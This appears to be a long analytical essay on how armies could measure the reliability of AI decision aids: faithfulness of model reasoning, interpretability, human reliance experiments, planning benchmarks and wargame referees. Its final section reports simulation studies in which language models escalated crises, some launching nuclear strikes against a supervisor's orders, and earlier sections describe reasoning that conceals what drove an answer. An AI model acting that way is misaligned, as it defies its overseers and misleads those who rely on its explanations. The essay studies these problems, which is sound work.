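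Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) tested models on more than 30,000 questions without letting them write first. GPT-5.5 could solve half of the problems that take a person a little over three minutes, and the length of problem that models can solve at this rate has doubled roughly every year for six years. A person can often judge in less than three minutes whether a lorry is a launcher. If a model can make such a judgement without writing, the paragraph it writes may have played no part in producing the answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, reports that monitorability, the degree to which people can detect problems by reading a model's reasoning, was lower in its new model GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading American developers publishes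 results for a full set of faithfulness tests.

### Tracing the computation

Researchers can also try to examine the computation directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Single neurons in such a model usually have many unrelated roles, so the researchers trained a replacement model with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they graphed which features activated which others on the way to the answer. The replacement never matches the original exactly, so the graph also includes "error nodes" for the parts nobody can interpret.

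When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph suggested that it had first represented Texas and then looked for the capital. To check, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on those for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a heatmap or a paragraph of reasoning, because the graph led to a correct prediction about the inside of the model.

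In March 2025 Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they had tried, though they found this hard to quantify precisely. Even in those cases they had captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms, and they chose the published examples because they had worked. When the model wrote rhyming poems, they found signs in about half of them that it had planned the rhyme in advance. They couldn't tell whether it hadn't planned the others or their tools had missed the planning. Similarly, a graph without a feature for mud wouldn't show that mud had no effect.

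When Anthropic announced the work, it wrote that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. An intelligence summary runs to thousands of words. A commander with a few minutes can't use this method, but engineers investigating a wrong label afterwards might, if somebody built the tools for that model.

### Wrong about the system, right about the lorry

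Suppose a language model reads a file on the lorry and concludes that it is a launcher. It gives as its reasons that the lorry left a missile depot at nine o'clock and that a second drone photographed a raising arm. But the answer changed from "tanker" to "launcher" because of an analyst's opinion in a note in the file, which the model's reasoning doesn't mention.

The explanation is false as an account of what the model did. But staff can look up the depot report and the photograph it cites, and if both are genuine, they support the label. Staff will also find out if the model made up the photograph. The commander can therefore use the explanation as a list of leads for checking the label.

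The unfaithfulness still does damage in two ways. The commander is likely to count the model and the analyst as two sources that agree, when the model was repeating the analyst. Suppose the analyst's note changes the model's answer in 30 cases out of 100. In Young's tests, models mentioned hints of this kind about 54% of the time. At that rate, the model's reasoning would leave out the note's influence in 14 of the 30 cases. If the model never mentions the note in the other 70, then 14 of the 84 answers that seem independent of it, or one in six, aren't. Staff also can't correct for this until someone measures the rate for lorries, which could be quite different because Young's models were answering exam questions.

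An explanation can also mislead by leaving out evidence. A model that writes reasons to fit an answer may list three true facts in favour of "launcher" and omit the delivery schedule showing that the lorry carries fuel. Staff who check the three facts will find no mistakes, so they also need to ask for the evidence against the label or, better, search the file for it themselves.

### What would make explanations dependable

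Explanations can be wrong, as labels can, so an army would have to measure their error rate in much the same way. For the launcher aid or its language-model successor, testers would plant possible causes, such as mud, an analyst's opinion or an outdated map, and rerun each case to check their effect. They would need several hundred cases in which the planted cause changed the output and several hundred in which it was present but made no difference. The explanation should name the cause in the first group and not in the second. Without the second group, an explanation that always listed every input would get a perfect score.

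By the 3/n rule, 300 independent cases without an omission would put the omission rate below 1%. An army should require at least that before accepting an explanation in place of a check of the evidence. The result would have to hold separately for each type of cause, since Young found that models mentioned some kinds of hint far more often than others. Testers would also have to repeat the tests after each retraining.

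Tests with planted causes check only for causes the testers think of. A second test, similar to Mayne and colleagues' method, would show whether people who have read the explanations can predict the aid's labels on new images, including images it mislabels. Current results fall well short of both standards. The best model in Young's study left out the hint in about a tenth of cases, and the frontier models in Mayne and colleagues' main comparison gave highly misleading explanations in roughly 6% to 9% of cases.

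In the meantime, staff can sometimes find out whether the analyst's note affected the aid's answer without an explanation. They can delete the note and rerun the case, as with the report of the destroyed bridge, repeating this several times if the aid's answers vary. But somebody first has to think of checking the note.

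## Which kind of knowledge helps people catch errors?

A map of failure regions or a faithful explanation is useful to a commander only if it improves her decisions. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments on this. In a typical experiment, people label images or answer questions with an aid's help, and the researchers give some of them extra information about the aid and compare the groups' scores.

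The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting an aid's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An analyst's score can rise without appropriate reliance. Suppose the launcher aid is right about 80 lorries in 100, and the analyst alone is right about 60. If an impressive display persuades him to accept every label, his score rises by 20 points, but he catches none of the aid's errors.

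Much of the early research has this problem. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies that credited explanations with better decisions and found that in each one, the aid alone would have done better than the people using it. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the aid, but the aid alone was right 87% of the time. Results are therefore more informative when they separate cases where the aid was right from cases where it was wrong.

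### People who know where the aid fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested a simple version of the reliability view. They recruited 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked each person to spot fake hotel reviews, name what satellite images showed, or identify birds. A third of the people worked alone, a third saw an aid's output, and the rest saw the output and, on difficult cases, a note such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

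The researchers made up the aid's outputs so that everyone would see the same number of errors in 30 cases. The aid was wrong in one of 20 ordinary cases, three of five cases of one difficult kind, and four of five of another. For birds, one difficult kind was a pair of similar wrens and the other was a pair of similar woodpeckers. The aid was right in 22 of the 30 cases, or 73%, although the researchers told people it was 90% accurate.

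On the reviews and the birds, people who saw the notes did better than people who worked alone. They did no better on the satellite images, where people were right about 90% of the time without help. Overall, the difference between people who saw the notes and people who saw only the aid's output did not reach statistical significance in the notes' favor on any of the three jobs. People caught errors most clearly on the woodpeckers. There, people who saw only the aid's output did worse than people who worked alone, because they trusted the aid, and the notes undid this harm. The notes made no significant difference in the other five difficult groups.

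The fake-review results show that people may make little use of an error rate. A review is either genuine or fake, so anyone who knows that the aid is right about only 20% of a certain kind of review can reverse its labels on them and be right about 80%. A person who accepted the aid's labels on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed them on the ten difficult ones would have got 26 out of 30. On average, people who saw the notes scored below the 22 that the aid got by itself. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that these people didn't know whether to override the aid even when they knew it was probably wrong.

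A commander can't solve the problem at night by reversing the launcher aid's labels. The aid is still right about 75% of night images, so she would be wrong about three times in four. She needs some way to judge the lorry for herself. The notes probably helped with the woodpeckers because people could tell the two apart once they had a reason to look closely.

Lessons before people start work may help more than notes during it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, wrote a program that compares people's past answers with the aid's and looks for groups of cases in which people tend to trust the aid when they should trust themselves, or the reverse. A language model then describes each group. In each lesson, a person tries a case from one group and learns whether their answer and the aid's were right. They then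 read the description and see how well people and the aid do on such cases. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Some people then looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, with 50 people in each group, and others answered multiple-choice exam questions. During the work, some also saw reminders to use or ignore the aid on the groups of cases that the program had found.

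| Who answered | Traffic lights, % right | Exam questions, % right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Aid alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People with the aid | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with the aid, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| People with the aid and reminders, no lessons | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| People with the aid, lessons and reminders | 79.9 | 73.7 |

On traffic lights, people who used the aid with the lessons were 5.4 points more accurate than people who used it without them, and this was the only significant gain over that group. Everyone who used the aid had first read a card, much like the commander's test table, that gave the aid's accuracy overall and in several conditions, such as 90% on images with more than five traffic lights and 62% on images with one to four. People who had the aid and the card but no lessons did about as well as people working alone. Mozannar and colleagues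 didn't test the aid without the card, so the card may have helped a little, but the lessons evidently taught people something that the card's figures hadn't.

The reminders are closer to a warning on the commander's screen. They added nothing significant on traffic lights. On the exam questions, people given reminders without lessons scored about five points lower than people with only the aid, and took six seconds longer per question. The drop in score was only weakly significant, but these results give an army little reason to rely on pop-up warnings.

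The lessons didn't help with the exam questions either. The aid for those questions was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that was 20 points more accurate than people alone and gave a one-sentence explanation of each answer. Many of these explanations expressed uncertainty, and Mozannar and colleagues suspect that this already helped people see when not to trust an answer. If they are right, the explanations helped people in the same way the lessons did with traffic lights. Nobody tested this by removing the explanations.

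They also describe an earlier experiment in which people had to work out the aid's failure regions for themselves from examples and describe them. Only half got the regions right, and that half performed significantly better than the rest. This is a problem for Wood's idea that soldiers should come to know a system by handling it, because some soldiers would probably form a wrong idea of when the system fails and still feel just as familiar with it.

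Rieger and colleagues (2025) also report a benefit from telling people about an aid's weak points, in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*. People in such a task manage a changing situation, which resembles work in a command post more closely than naming birds does.

### Friend, foe and camouflage

A few older experiments used military tasks. In one, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003, *The role of trust in automation reliance*) showed university students slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an American army post, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

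That explanation, a form of mechanism knowledge, made students trust and use the aid more, even when this wasn't warranted. An officer who learns why the launcher aid makes mistakes may likewise forgive those mistakes more easily. She would then be less likely to abandon a good aid after one wrong label, but the explanation wouldn't help her notice the next one.

In *Trust in and reliance on an automated combat identification system* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009), people in a simulated battle used an imperfect aid to tell friends from enemies. Those who had learned how reliable the aid was relied on it more appropriately than those who had to guess. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond identity*, showed the aid's reliability on the display and found that the form of the display affected how well people adjusted to that reliability.

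These two experiments support telling people the error rate, and they are closer to the commander's decision than the hotel-review studies are. But her problem is harder, because the experimenters set the aid's reliability themselves, whereas an army has to estimate it and the enemy may then change it.

### People who know why the aid gave this answer

For their own experiment, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the aid were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The aid got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions right. Some people saw only its answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that counted most in a review or gave a short argument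 for the answer to a law question. Everyone learned after each item whether they were right.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the aid's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also had an explanation of that answer. On the other two tasks, people with the aid also did better than either people or the aid alone, and explanations did not significantly improve their scores. Highlights chosen by a person were no better than the software's.

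On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the aid's answer made people more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when the aid was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The book reviews showed the opposite effect. Explaining the answer made people about five points more accurate when the aid was wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that most of the aid's mistakes on the reviews were easy to spot. People who noticed a few obvious mistakes may have become suspicious of the aid and read its explanations more critically.

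They also tried to make people suspicious of the aid when its confidence was low by showing the case for its second choice as well as its first. People agreed with the unsure aid less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. As with the fake reviews, doubting an answer helped only if people could also work out the right one.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared confidence with explanation more directly. Participants guessed whether someone's income was above a certain level. A confidence score helped them judge when to trust the model, but an explanation of the particular prediction didn't. Better-placed trust didn't make their decisions more accurate, probably because they knew too little about incomes that the model didn't. Bansal and colleagues report that participants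 in this study were right 65% of the time alone and at most about 73% with the model, which was right 75% of the time by itself.

All of these people were amateurs at their tasks. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with trouble breathing. Alone, they were right 73.0% of the time. A good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with a heatmap of the X-ray.

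The researchers also showed the clinicians deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients because they were old. The heatmaps for these models highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, so a careful reader could have seen that something was wrong. A biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without a heatmap and by 9.1 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These models resemble the launcher aid that reacts to mud, paired with a display that correctly highlights the mud, and the trained clinicians mostly followed them anyway.

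### Explanations that people can check

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports both the most favourable result for explanations and an unfavourable one. The researchers first gave 27 master's students puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the aid's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answers each time.

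The students were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the aid's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the aid's answer but rose after the explanation. When the aid was wrong, they were right about a third of the time both before and after the explanation. With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

A second experiment with 100 students had similar results. They solved 24.6% of the puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the aid. Also seeing a written explanation, a heatmap or the aid's probability for each option made no significant difference.

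Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers picked questions so that six of its ten answers were right.

| What students saw with the aid's answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they corrected | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
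| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The students who read the model's explanations were the only group to beat the aid's own score of 60%. They scored 24 points higher than students who saw only the answer. About 16 of those points came from accepting more of the right answers and 8 from correcting more of the wrong ones. Explanations helped people catch errors here, although more than half of the errors still got through.

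Cohen and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped with the LSAT questions but not the puzzles because a written argument suits a written problem, while a student who reads a paragraph about shapes has to translate it back into a picture. A simpler reason may also be that everything needed to check an argument about an LSAT question is on the page. If the argument misreads a sentence, the student can look at the sentence, so the explanation gives reasons the student can check.

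A heatmap on a blurred X-ray, or a highlighted cylinder on a dark lorry, gives the reader no source to look up. If that is why the results differ, a commander should expect explanations of intelligence summaries to help more than explanations of images, because staff can open the report that the aid cites.

The evidence for this is thin, though. The two tasks also differed in the model, the quality of its explanations and how informative its probabilities were, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't separate these factors. Their experiment took its expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' materials. Anyone could check those against the page too, but they helped much less.

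### The pooled results

Experiments with 20 or 50 people in a group disagree partly by chance, so researchers combine them. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on classification tasks. XAI, or explainable AI, refers to methods that explain a model's outputs. People who had an aid with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no aid, a moderate gain, and 0.09 better than people who had the same kind of aid without explanations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their average.

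If scores in a task have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations is less than one point. The 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.16, so the gain is probably real, but it is smaller in better studies. In studies with a high risk of bias, for instance because the researchers excluded many participants after the fact, the gain was 0.28. In the most careful studies it was 0.05, which isn't significantly different from zero.

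Haag found no reliable difference between highlighting features, showing similar examples and describing what would have changed the output. Results varied between studies, but a handful of unusual ones accounted for most of the variation. Without them, the average gain was 0.10 and the remaining results agreed fairly well, so the near-zero average probably isn't a mix of explanations that help a lot and others that do harm.

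*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares people using an aid with whichever does better alone, the person or the aid. Across 74 studies, people using an aid did worse on average. They tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the aid, and worse than the aid alone when the aid was better. Neither confidence scores nor explanations changed these results.

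Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that most gave people no chance to learn. People typically did about 30 cases in one session with no practice. Only ten studies had conditions with outcome feedback, where people learned the correct answer as they went along.

Berger and colleagues compared the two sorts of study, again in standard deviations. Here, zero means that people with the aid did as well as the people alone or the aid alone, whichever was better.

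| Studies in which people saw explanations | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With outcome feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without outcome feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues take this to mean that explanations help mainly when people can find out which of them to believe. That makes sense for the launcher aid. An analyst who sees "mud on the wheels" given as the reason for twenty labels, and learns each time what the vehicle was, will find out that mud is a poor reason. If he never learns what the vehicles were, he can judge the explanations only by his own idea of a good reason.

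The result is correlational, as Berger and colleagues stress. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned some people to get feedback and others not to, so the studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. The interval for explanations with feedback also includes zero.

The positive figure is also easy to misread because it compares people using an aid with whichever does better alone, the person or the aid. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, one of the ten with feedback, people using the aid did better than either they or the aid did alone, and they did equally well without explanations. The designers had also matched the aid's accuracy to people's, which leaves more room for such a gain whatever the display looks like. Berger and colleagues checked the factors that Vaccaro's team had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the result held. Still, only an experiment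 that varies feedback can show whether feedback is responsible.

### From the laboratory to the command post

Even if the results were clearer, a commander would differ from the people in these experiments, most of whom were students or paid volunteers working on a screen. Berger and colleagues found that all 370 comparisons in the pooled studies came from laboratory or online settings in which people did one task at a time. Participants spent about 17 seconds on a review in Bansal's experiment and six to nine seconds on a traffic light in Mozannar's. None of them were tired or under fire, and no enemy was choosing the cases.

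Expertise might make officers better at this than students, but the medical results are discouraging. The clinicians in Jabbour's study followed the biased model, and the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study got no average benefit from an algorithm that was more accurate than most of them. None of the experiments described here tested officers on a command decision. Asking officers how far they trust AI wouldn't replace such a test. Cabrera's notes changed how people used the aid on woodpeckers but not how much they said they trusted it, and the students in Cohen's study grew more confident but no more accurate.

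The aids in these experiments were also wrong far more often than an army would accept, in roughly 16% to 40% of cases, because researchers need errors to study. The launcher aid is wrong in 2% of cases in open desert by day. An analyst who checks 30 of its labels in those conditions has a 55% chance of seeing no error, and Hawley's warning about people who watch a machine that is nearly always right applies to him.

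Whether an intervention helps or harms can depend on how often the aid errs. Suppose a lesson makes analysts more sceptical, so that they catch half of the aid's errors but also reject 5% of its correct labels. The table shows the number of errors caught and correct labels rejected over 1,000 labels.

| Aid's error rate | Errors caught | Correct labels rejected | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 30 | 170 fewer mistakes |
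| 2% | 10 | 49 | 39 more mistakes |

An army that tested the lesson at 40% would adopt it, and would then do worse in the desert by day. It would also have to weigh the two kinds of mistake, because they are rarely equally harmful in war and a single accuracy score doesn't reflect the difference.

Feedback may be the hardest condition to carry over from experiments to the field. In nearly all the pooled comparisons that included feedback, people got it after every case. A commander may learn what a flagged vehicle was a week later, or not at all. The feedback she does get is also one-sided. Suppose the aid flags 100 vehicles and 80 of them are launchers. She acts on 80 flags, of which 70 are right, and rejects 20, of which ten are right. If her staff investigate only the vehicles she acted on, she hears about the ten false flags but never about the ten launchers she let go. She sees no harm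 from rejecting flags, so she is likely to reject more of them. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning even in the laboratory.

An army can partly solve this by giving the feedback in training. It already has the 2,000 test images and knows what each one shows. An analyst could work through a few hundred of them in two days, including many night images and warehouses, and see the correct answer after each one. This is close to what Mozannar and colleagues did with traffic lights. But they tested people right after the lessons, so their result doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Analysts would also need new lessons each time the aid is retrained.

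The experiments may underrate the value of knowing when an aid fails, because their participants could only accept an output or replace it with their own answer. People who read the notes on the fake reviews, for example, couldn't gather more evidence. The commander, by contrast, can send a second drone. Even if she can't identify a covered lorry at night herself, knowing that the aid is bad at it helps her decide where to send that drone.

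### An experiment that compares the two directly

None of these experiments compared people taught where an aid fails with people given an explanation of each output. An army could run that comparison with the launcher aid, assigning its own officers at random to four groups.

| Group | Lessons on where the aid fails | Explanation with each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |
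| 4 | Yes | Yes |

Every officer would see the same images and labels. For each image, she could accept the label, reject it, or use some of a limited supply of drone flights to take a second look. The explanation might show which part of the image changes the label when blanked out. Engineers would have to confirm beforehand that the explanations were accurate, because otherwise a poor result for group 3 might simply be due to false explanations.

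The results would depend heavily on which errors the aid makes. If all of its wrong labels came from regions covered in the lessons, such as night, group 2 would have an unfair advantage, and if none did, the lessons would be useless. So half of the errors should come from regions that the lessons describe and half from a fault that nobody has mentioned, such as a tendency to flag muddy lorries. Wood's view implies that group 2 will do about as well as group 4 on the first half. The case for explanations depends on groups 3 and 4 doing better on the second half, because a highlight on a muddy wheel is the only warning those officers could get.

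The researchers would count correct labels accepted and wrong labels rejected separately, and would also record time and drone flights. In some sessions a quarter of the labels would be wrong, and in others one in fifty, because an officer may behave quite differently at the two error rates.

The required sample is large but reasonable. Suppose officers without explanations catch 40% of the aid's errors, and the army wants to detect a rise to 50%. If every decision were independent, an 80% chance of detecting that rise would require about 390 wrong labels on each side of the comparison. But decisions by the same officer tend to be similar. If each officer sees ten wrong labels and her decisions have a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises to about 740 wrong labels, or 74 officers, on each side. Each officer counts in both comparisons, so about 150 would be enough to test lessons and explanations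 together. The sessions with rare errors would take much longer, because an officer has to review 500 labels to see ten wrong ones.

To test the result about feedback, the army would tell half of each group the right answer after every image and the other half only at the end. Finding out whether explanations help more with feedback than without it would take about four times as many officers, nearly 600, because it means comparing two uncertain differences. A third version, in which officers get answers late and only for the vehicles they chose to strike, would be most like war.

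## What counts as failure for plans and assessments?

An army could score that experiment because it would already know what every vehicle was. Many outputs that reach a commander can't be scored this way. If an aid advises her to cross a river by the northern bridge and the army crosses there, nobody sees how a crossing by the southern bridge would have gone.

The outputs in this table are invented examples, in order from the easiest to score to the hardest.

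| Output | Example | When someone can score it | What blurs the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | This lorry is a launcher | Within hours or days, if somebody looks | Some vehicles burn or drive away |
| Forecast | There is a 70% chance of an attack on the bridge by Friday | On Friday | The commander's response may change the result |
| Estimate of intent | The enemy's exercise is cover for an invasion | After years, or never | The enemy may change his mind |
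| Plan | Cross by the northern bridge at four in the morning | After the battle, for the chosen plan only | Luck, and the missing alternatives |

A forecast can be hard to score even after its date has passed, because acting on it can change the outcome. Suppose a decision aid predicts that the enemy will attack a bridge on Friday. If the commander reinforces the bridge and the enemy stays away, she can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or her response worked. Estimates of intent have a further problem, because intentions can change. A general may plan an invasion on Tuesday and drop the idea on Thursday, so the absence of an invasion doesn't show that Tuesday's estimate was wrong. His papers might show whether it was, but historians may never read them.

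Even a clear result is weak evidence of how good a plan was. Suppose a commander's aid gives her one of two plans, one that would succeed seven times in ten and another that would succeed five times in ten, and she has no idea which one she has. If she carries it out and wins, the odds that she had the better plan are 7 to 5, so her confidence should rise only from 50% to 58%.

Testers who can't wait to find out whether a plan or assessment was right, or who never will, use substitute measures. They check the output against rules, ask experts to rate it, play it out in a wargame, or run the aid again to see whether it gives the same output.

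### Plans that could work

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), on software for planning air operations. In the second, developers had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three courses of action, the alternative plans a staff offers a commander, in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. He added that some of the tools' plans weren't completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as not allowing for the right kind of sensor in particular weather.

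The Air Force's account is more favourable. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. She also writes that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, and that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and an officer who spent 30 seconds on each of the 6,000 would need 50 hours to check them.

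The most quoted figure comes from the third experiment. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their courses of action met that standard.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The planners mainly knew air operations, but the Air Force deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems involving other services and an hour to solve them. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual data. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the briefing documents for its software beforehand. The Air Force counts drafting courses of action as only one of 13 steps toward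 an executable plan.

Picking the best of several tools also inflates the result. Suppose six tools each write 30 plans, and every plan has an 85% chance of being viable. There is about a one in four chance that at least one tool will produce 29 or more viable plans, a score of about 97% or higher. Henley doesn't give the number of plans behind the real figure or the criteria for calling a plan valid.

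The weather is a bigger worry because the simulation in the third experiment couldn't fully include it, so people announced effects such as airfield closures manually. We may therefore learn little from the 97% about mistakes like the one Claude described after the second experiment.

Viability is still worth checking, because software can test every plan for fuel, range and timing before the commander sees it. Unlike an error rate, the result applies to the specific plan she is considering. But viability is only a minimum, since two viable plans might hit the same target, with one likely to lose two aircraft and the other eight. *WARBENCH* (2026) applies the same idea to the law. Experts turn legal limits into a list of requirements, and an AI judge checks whether a course of action respects them, though a plan that meets them all can still lose the battle.

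The Air Force ran a follow-up experiment in May 2026. Ohlund said initial trends showed significantly faster decisions, though the data were still being analyzed (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). Speed is easier to report because measuring it only requires timing the decisions.

### When planners disagree about the score

In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) tried to score mission analysis, which is harder to score than viability. In this step, a staff works out what its orders require, which facts it can rely on, what it must assume and where the risks lie, before anyone proposes a plan. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 criteria describing what a good brief should do or which mistakes it should avoid. An AI judge marked the briefs that language models wrote.

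The best of the 20 models got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of 16, the models met 58% of the requirements when a document stated the answer outright and 33% when they had to infer it. About 60% of the failures were omissions. In one case, a table in the documents named seven partner governments. The model cited the table three times but wrote only "willing regional partners", which is not false but is too vague for a staff to plan from.

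Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also asked four trained planners to mark the same 190 items. The planners split two against two on 26 of them, and their overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These were small items with written conditions for passing, so planners would probably disagree more about a whole plan. The 62% therefore depends on judgments that qualified people only partly share, unlike the launcher aid's 2% error rate, which was measured against what the vehicles were.

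No one knows what a human staff would score either, because the planners marked briefs but didn't write any. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say a human brief takes a planning team a week or more.

A single score can also hide a difference that matters to a commander. The benchmark gives up to nine points for meeting a requirement and deducts up to nine for a harmful mistake. If 100 points are available, a brief that earns 60 and makes no harmful mistakes gets the same score as one that earns 78 but loses 18 for two of the worst mistakes. In the real results, GPT-6 Astra made the fewest harmful mistakes but came fifth on covering the required content.

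Experts may also reject a good plan because it is unusual, and no marking scheme removes this weakness from their ratings. Sherman, for example, opposed Grant's plan for Vicksburg, which succeeded.

### Wargames and their referees

A wargame produces a winner, but it may not avoid this problem, because somebody has to write the simulation's rules, and those rules can reward the same things that the experts do. In 2024 Goecks and Waytowich published COA-GPT, an early system that uses a language model to draft courses of action, and judged its plans by the results of simulated engagements.

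*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) evaluates plans with two checks that are not independent. The first scores each plan against a list drawn from military doctrine, with items such as clear objectives and sufficient supplies. The second is a simple wargame based on Lanchester's equations, which calculate each side's losses from the strength of the other. The wargame adjusts each force's combat power for the quality of its plan and its fit with doctrine, so doctrine affects both results. For example, a force of 80 whose plan earns a 30% bonus counts as 104 and beats an otherwise equally effective force of 100 with no bonus. The developers describe both checks as intentionally limited.

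Many wargames use a referee instead of equations, and a referee's rulings vary. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured this variation using 378 player actions from nine games about an AI security incident. For each action, the player states the odds of success, the referee sets a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines the outcome. Epstein kept the dice rolls fixed and had the same AI referee rule on every action again. When the referee had to start from the rulebook's target and could only adjust it, 3% to 6% of outcomes changed. When it could set the target freely, 14% to 16% changed.

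A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only eight because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. A plan might win 70% of games under either the rulebook or the panel, even if many of the individual wins depended on which one decided the game.

The rulebook gives the same ruling every time, but partly because its rulings depend on the player's own claims. If a player claims a 60% chance and lists as many arguments for the action as against it, the action succeeds on a roll of 9 or more, which is 60% of rolls. If he lists three more advantages than drawbacks, he needs only a 6 or more, and his chance rises to 75%. Across all 378 actions, the rulebook gave players an average chance of 74%, compared with the 59% they had claimed. A referee that reliably rewards plans for sounding good would be the worst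 kind for a commander. Epstein stresses that his study, which has not yet been peer reviewed, measures how much rulings vary, not which are right.

### Language models in simulated crises

Failure is especially hard to define in simulated crises, because nobody has a list of correct decisions for avoiding a nuclear war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two studies of such crises. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models act as leaders of rival nations. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Violent or nuclear actions were rare, but most of the models took some. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning didn't prevent it.

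According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash through nuclear crises lasting more than 300 turns in total, and all three readily crossed nuclear thresholds. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* also examines whether a model shows more restraint when people question it in another language, such as Japanese. If it does, the reliability envelope should include the language of the question, even though that has nothing to do with the enemy.

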